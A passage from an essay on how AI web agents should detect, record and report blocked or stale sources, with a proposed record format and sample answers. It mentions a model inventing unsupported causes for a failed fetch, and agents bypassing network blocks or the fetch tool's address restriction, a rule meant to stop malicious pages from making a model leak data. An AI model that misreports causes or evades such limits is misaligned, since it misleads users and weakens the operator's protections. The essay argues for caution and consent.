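Even a clear explanation of a block may not reach the model. Suppose the CDN for news.example returns a 451 with a full explanation. Anthropic's documented format for its fetch tool reports a failed fetch as one of eight error codes, with no further detail. A 451 would presumably become "url_not_accessible", and the model would not see the court, the law or the blocked-by link.

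Another code, "url_not_allowed", covers blocks by different parties. A Japanese version of Anthropic's documentation lists the code's causes as an organization's own domain rules, private addresses and robots.txt, the file where publishers state which robots may read their pages. The code doesn't show whether the publisher or the model's operator refused the request.

Google's tool provides less, returning only the page's address and a status of success, error, paywall or unsafe, according to Google Cloud's *UrlContextResult*. *Error from testing URL Context Tool*, a post by sseo on Google's developer forum, shows a failed request for a Reuters article from 2025. The tool returned only the generic error, but the model's reply listed a paywall, a login requirement or some other restriction as possible causes, none of which the status supported.

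The time of retrieval also matters, because services reuse stored pages. Chen and colleagues checked 90 frequently changing homepages using the fetch times that Anthropic's tool reports, and found that 65% of the answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. OpenAI, xAI and Google returned no fetch time in these tests, and none of the services showed one to the end user. Even a recent fetch time wouldn't always mean that the answer was current, because after OpenAI's service had fetched an updated page, about 60% of its answers still reflected the old version.

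Anthropic's documented errors don't include a time at all, so a remembered failure looks the same as a new one.

### A minimum record for each doubtful source

The following format is a proposal that nobody has tested with users. It has some indirect support, since Zhu and colleagues found that separate fields for status, evidence and limitations greatly reduced false claims of success.

The example describes a local agent that couldn't open the newspaper's article about the chemical plant fire.

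| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The exact address, and any redirects | news.example/fire, no redirects |
| Time | When each attempt took place, and the age of any stored page or error | December 3 at 14:05, 16:10 and 18:20, all new requests |
| Vantage point | The country and type of network | The user's home connection, in the country where the fire happened |
| Layer of failure | Search, DNS, TCP, TLS, HTTP or the text itself | TLS: a reset right after the browser named the site |
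| Checks made | Each check and its result, and any important check that the agent skipped | An independent resolver gave the same address. The same server accepted a connection that named another site. No test from a second network |
| Likely causes | Each plausible cause, with a level of confidence | A filter that reacts to the site's name: likely. A fault at the newspaper's server: possible. Owner and purpose of the filter: unknown |
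| Effect on the conclusion | What the user can't rely on without this source | The only available death toll comes from the state news agency |

Software should fill in the first four fields and the results of the checks, because a model supplying them from memory may invent them. The model can then assess the causes and the effect. It should express confidence in words such as "likely" and "possible", not in percentages.

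For an altered page, the agent should also record both versions of the changed passage and the date of each. Its answer should mention both versions, because silently choosing one would hide the difference from the user.

Most users will never read the full record, so the answer has to include the important parts. A poor report of the failure in the table might read:

> Official sources confirm that nobody died in the fire. The government has censored the local newspaper's coverage.

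A better one would be:

> The state news agency reports that nobody died in the fire, but I couldn't confirm this. The local newspaper's article failed to load three times from your home connection on December 3. Each time, the connection broke just after the browser sent the site's name. A filter on the network probably caused this, but the problem could also be the newspaper's server. I don't know who would run such a filter or why. If you like, I can request the article from a data center in another country.

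In the poor report, the agent treats the only source that loaded as confirmation, accuses the government without evidence of an order, and gives the user nothing to check. In the better report, the agent explains what is uncertain and why, and lets the user decide what to do next.

### When an agent may try another route

An agent can often find the missing facts in another newspaper or a hospital's statement without bypassing the block. It doesn't normally need special permission to do this, but it should mention the substitution. Using an archived copy is a borderline case. It's an ordinary fallback when a newspaper's server is down, but a school that blocks a site hasn't agreed to let pupils read it through an archive.

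Using a VPN, switching resolvers or sending the request from another country can get around a deliberate restriction. People often do this. On the IETF's page, Roman Danyliw, who reviewed the structured DNS standard, gives the example of a student who switches from the school's Wi-Fi to a mobile network to open a blocked site. But the student has chosen to take that risk, while an agent would be taking it on someone else's behalf.

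How much the agent could gain by pursuing a blocked or altered source depends on the question. The only independent account of a fatal fire may justify some trouble, but a tenth review of a robot vacuum doesn't. The agent has to weigh that gain against several possible drawbacks.

Local law may forbid the user from bypassing a block or using a tool to do so. An agent can rarely be sure how a particular country's law applies. A website's terms may also forbid evading its geoblocking, and a user who does so could lose their account.

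The operator of the agent or the network may have good reasons for setting limits. For example, Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, which makes it harder for a malicious page to trick the model into sending private data inside a web address. An agent that evaded this rule to investigate a block would weaken that protection. Wing and colleagues also note that people who switch to an unfiltered network lose any protection their filter gave them against malware and phishing.

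The most serious risk is to a user whose traffic somebody is watching. Nottingham and Adrian warn that opening an entry in a public database of blocks may reveal the user's address and interest in a banned site. Their proposal forbids applications from opening such entries automatically unless they use a proxy or similar protection. A local agent can expose the user in the same way by retrying a blocked request, so in a risky country it should ask the user before retrying. If the request comes from a data center instead, the AI company still learns of it.

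An agent should ask before getting around a block because the user faces most of the consequences and often knows things the agent doesn't, such as whether the network belongs to an employer. The agent also can't take back a request once it has crossed a monitored network. When it asks, it should name the site, the proposed route and who could see the request. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should leave the block in place and report what it couldn't retrieve. The user's consent isn't always enough, since an employee can't authorize an agent to bypass the employer's filter.

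An agent can cover a whole task with one permission request. In *Three AI Agents, Two Countries, and One Very Uneven World Wide Web*, Pakzad (2026) received nine permission requests per task from Claude and one from GPT, and approved them all.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

An agent that reports censorship too readily may wrongly accuse a government, or lead a user to distrust a newspaper whose server was merely down. It also makes its next warning harder to believe, even if correct. Signals from the network don't remove this risk, because an attacker who controls a resolver can report a block that doesn't exist. Nottingham and Adrian acknowledge this weakness in their proposal, though they think an attacker would gain little from it.

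The wording should go no further than the evidence:

| What the agent has established | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| One request failed | "The page didn't load." |
| The page fails repeatedly here and loads elsewhere | "The page loads from Germany but not from your connection." |
| The connection breaks only when it names this site | "A filter is probably blocking this site on your connection." |
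| A published order covers the site, and the block matches it | "Your provider is blocking this site under a court order." |

Accurate warnings can also become a problem if there are too many. Wing and colleagues note that people who often see certificate errors learn to click through them, and readers could learn to ignore notices about missing sources in the same way. In Zhang's test, about 21.5% of pages returned an explicit refusal. If refusals were independent, an agent that opened ten similar pages for each answer and reported every refusal would attach a warning to about 91% of its answers (1 − 0.785¹⁰).

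A simple rule is for the agent to mention a failure in its answer only if the missing page could change the conclusion, and to record other failures in a log the user can open. The newspaper's article could clearly change the answer about the death toll, but one missing gardening page probably wouldn't change an answer about when to plant tomatoes.

The agent should apply the same test to the failures as a group. If eight independent newspapers fail to load and two state outlets open normally, the user needs to know that only state sources remain, even if no single newspaper was essential.
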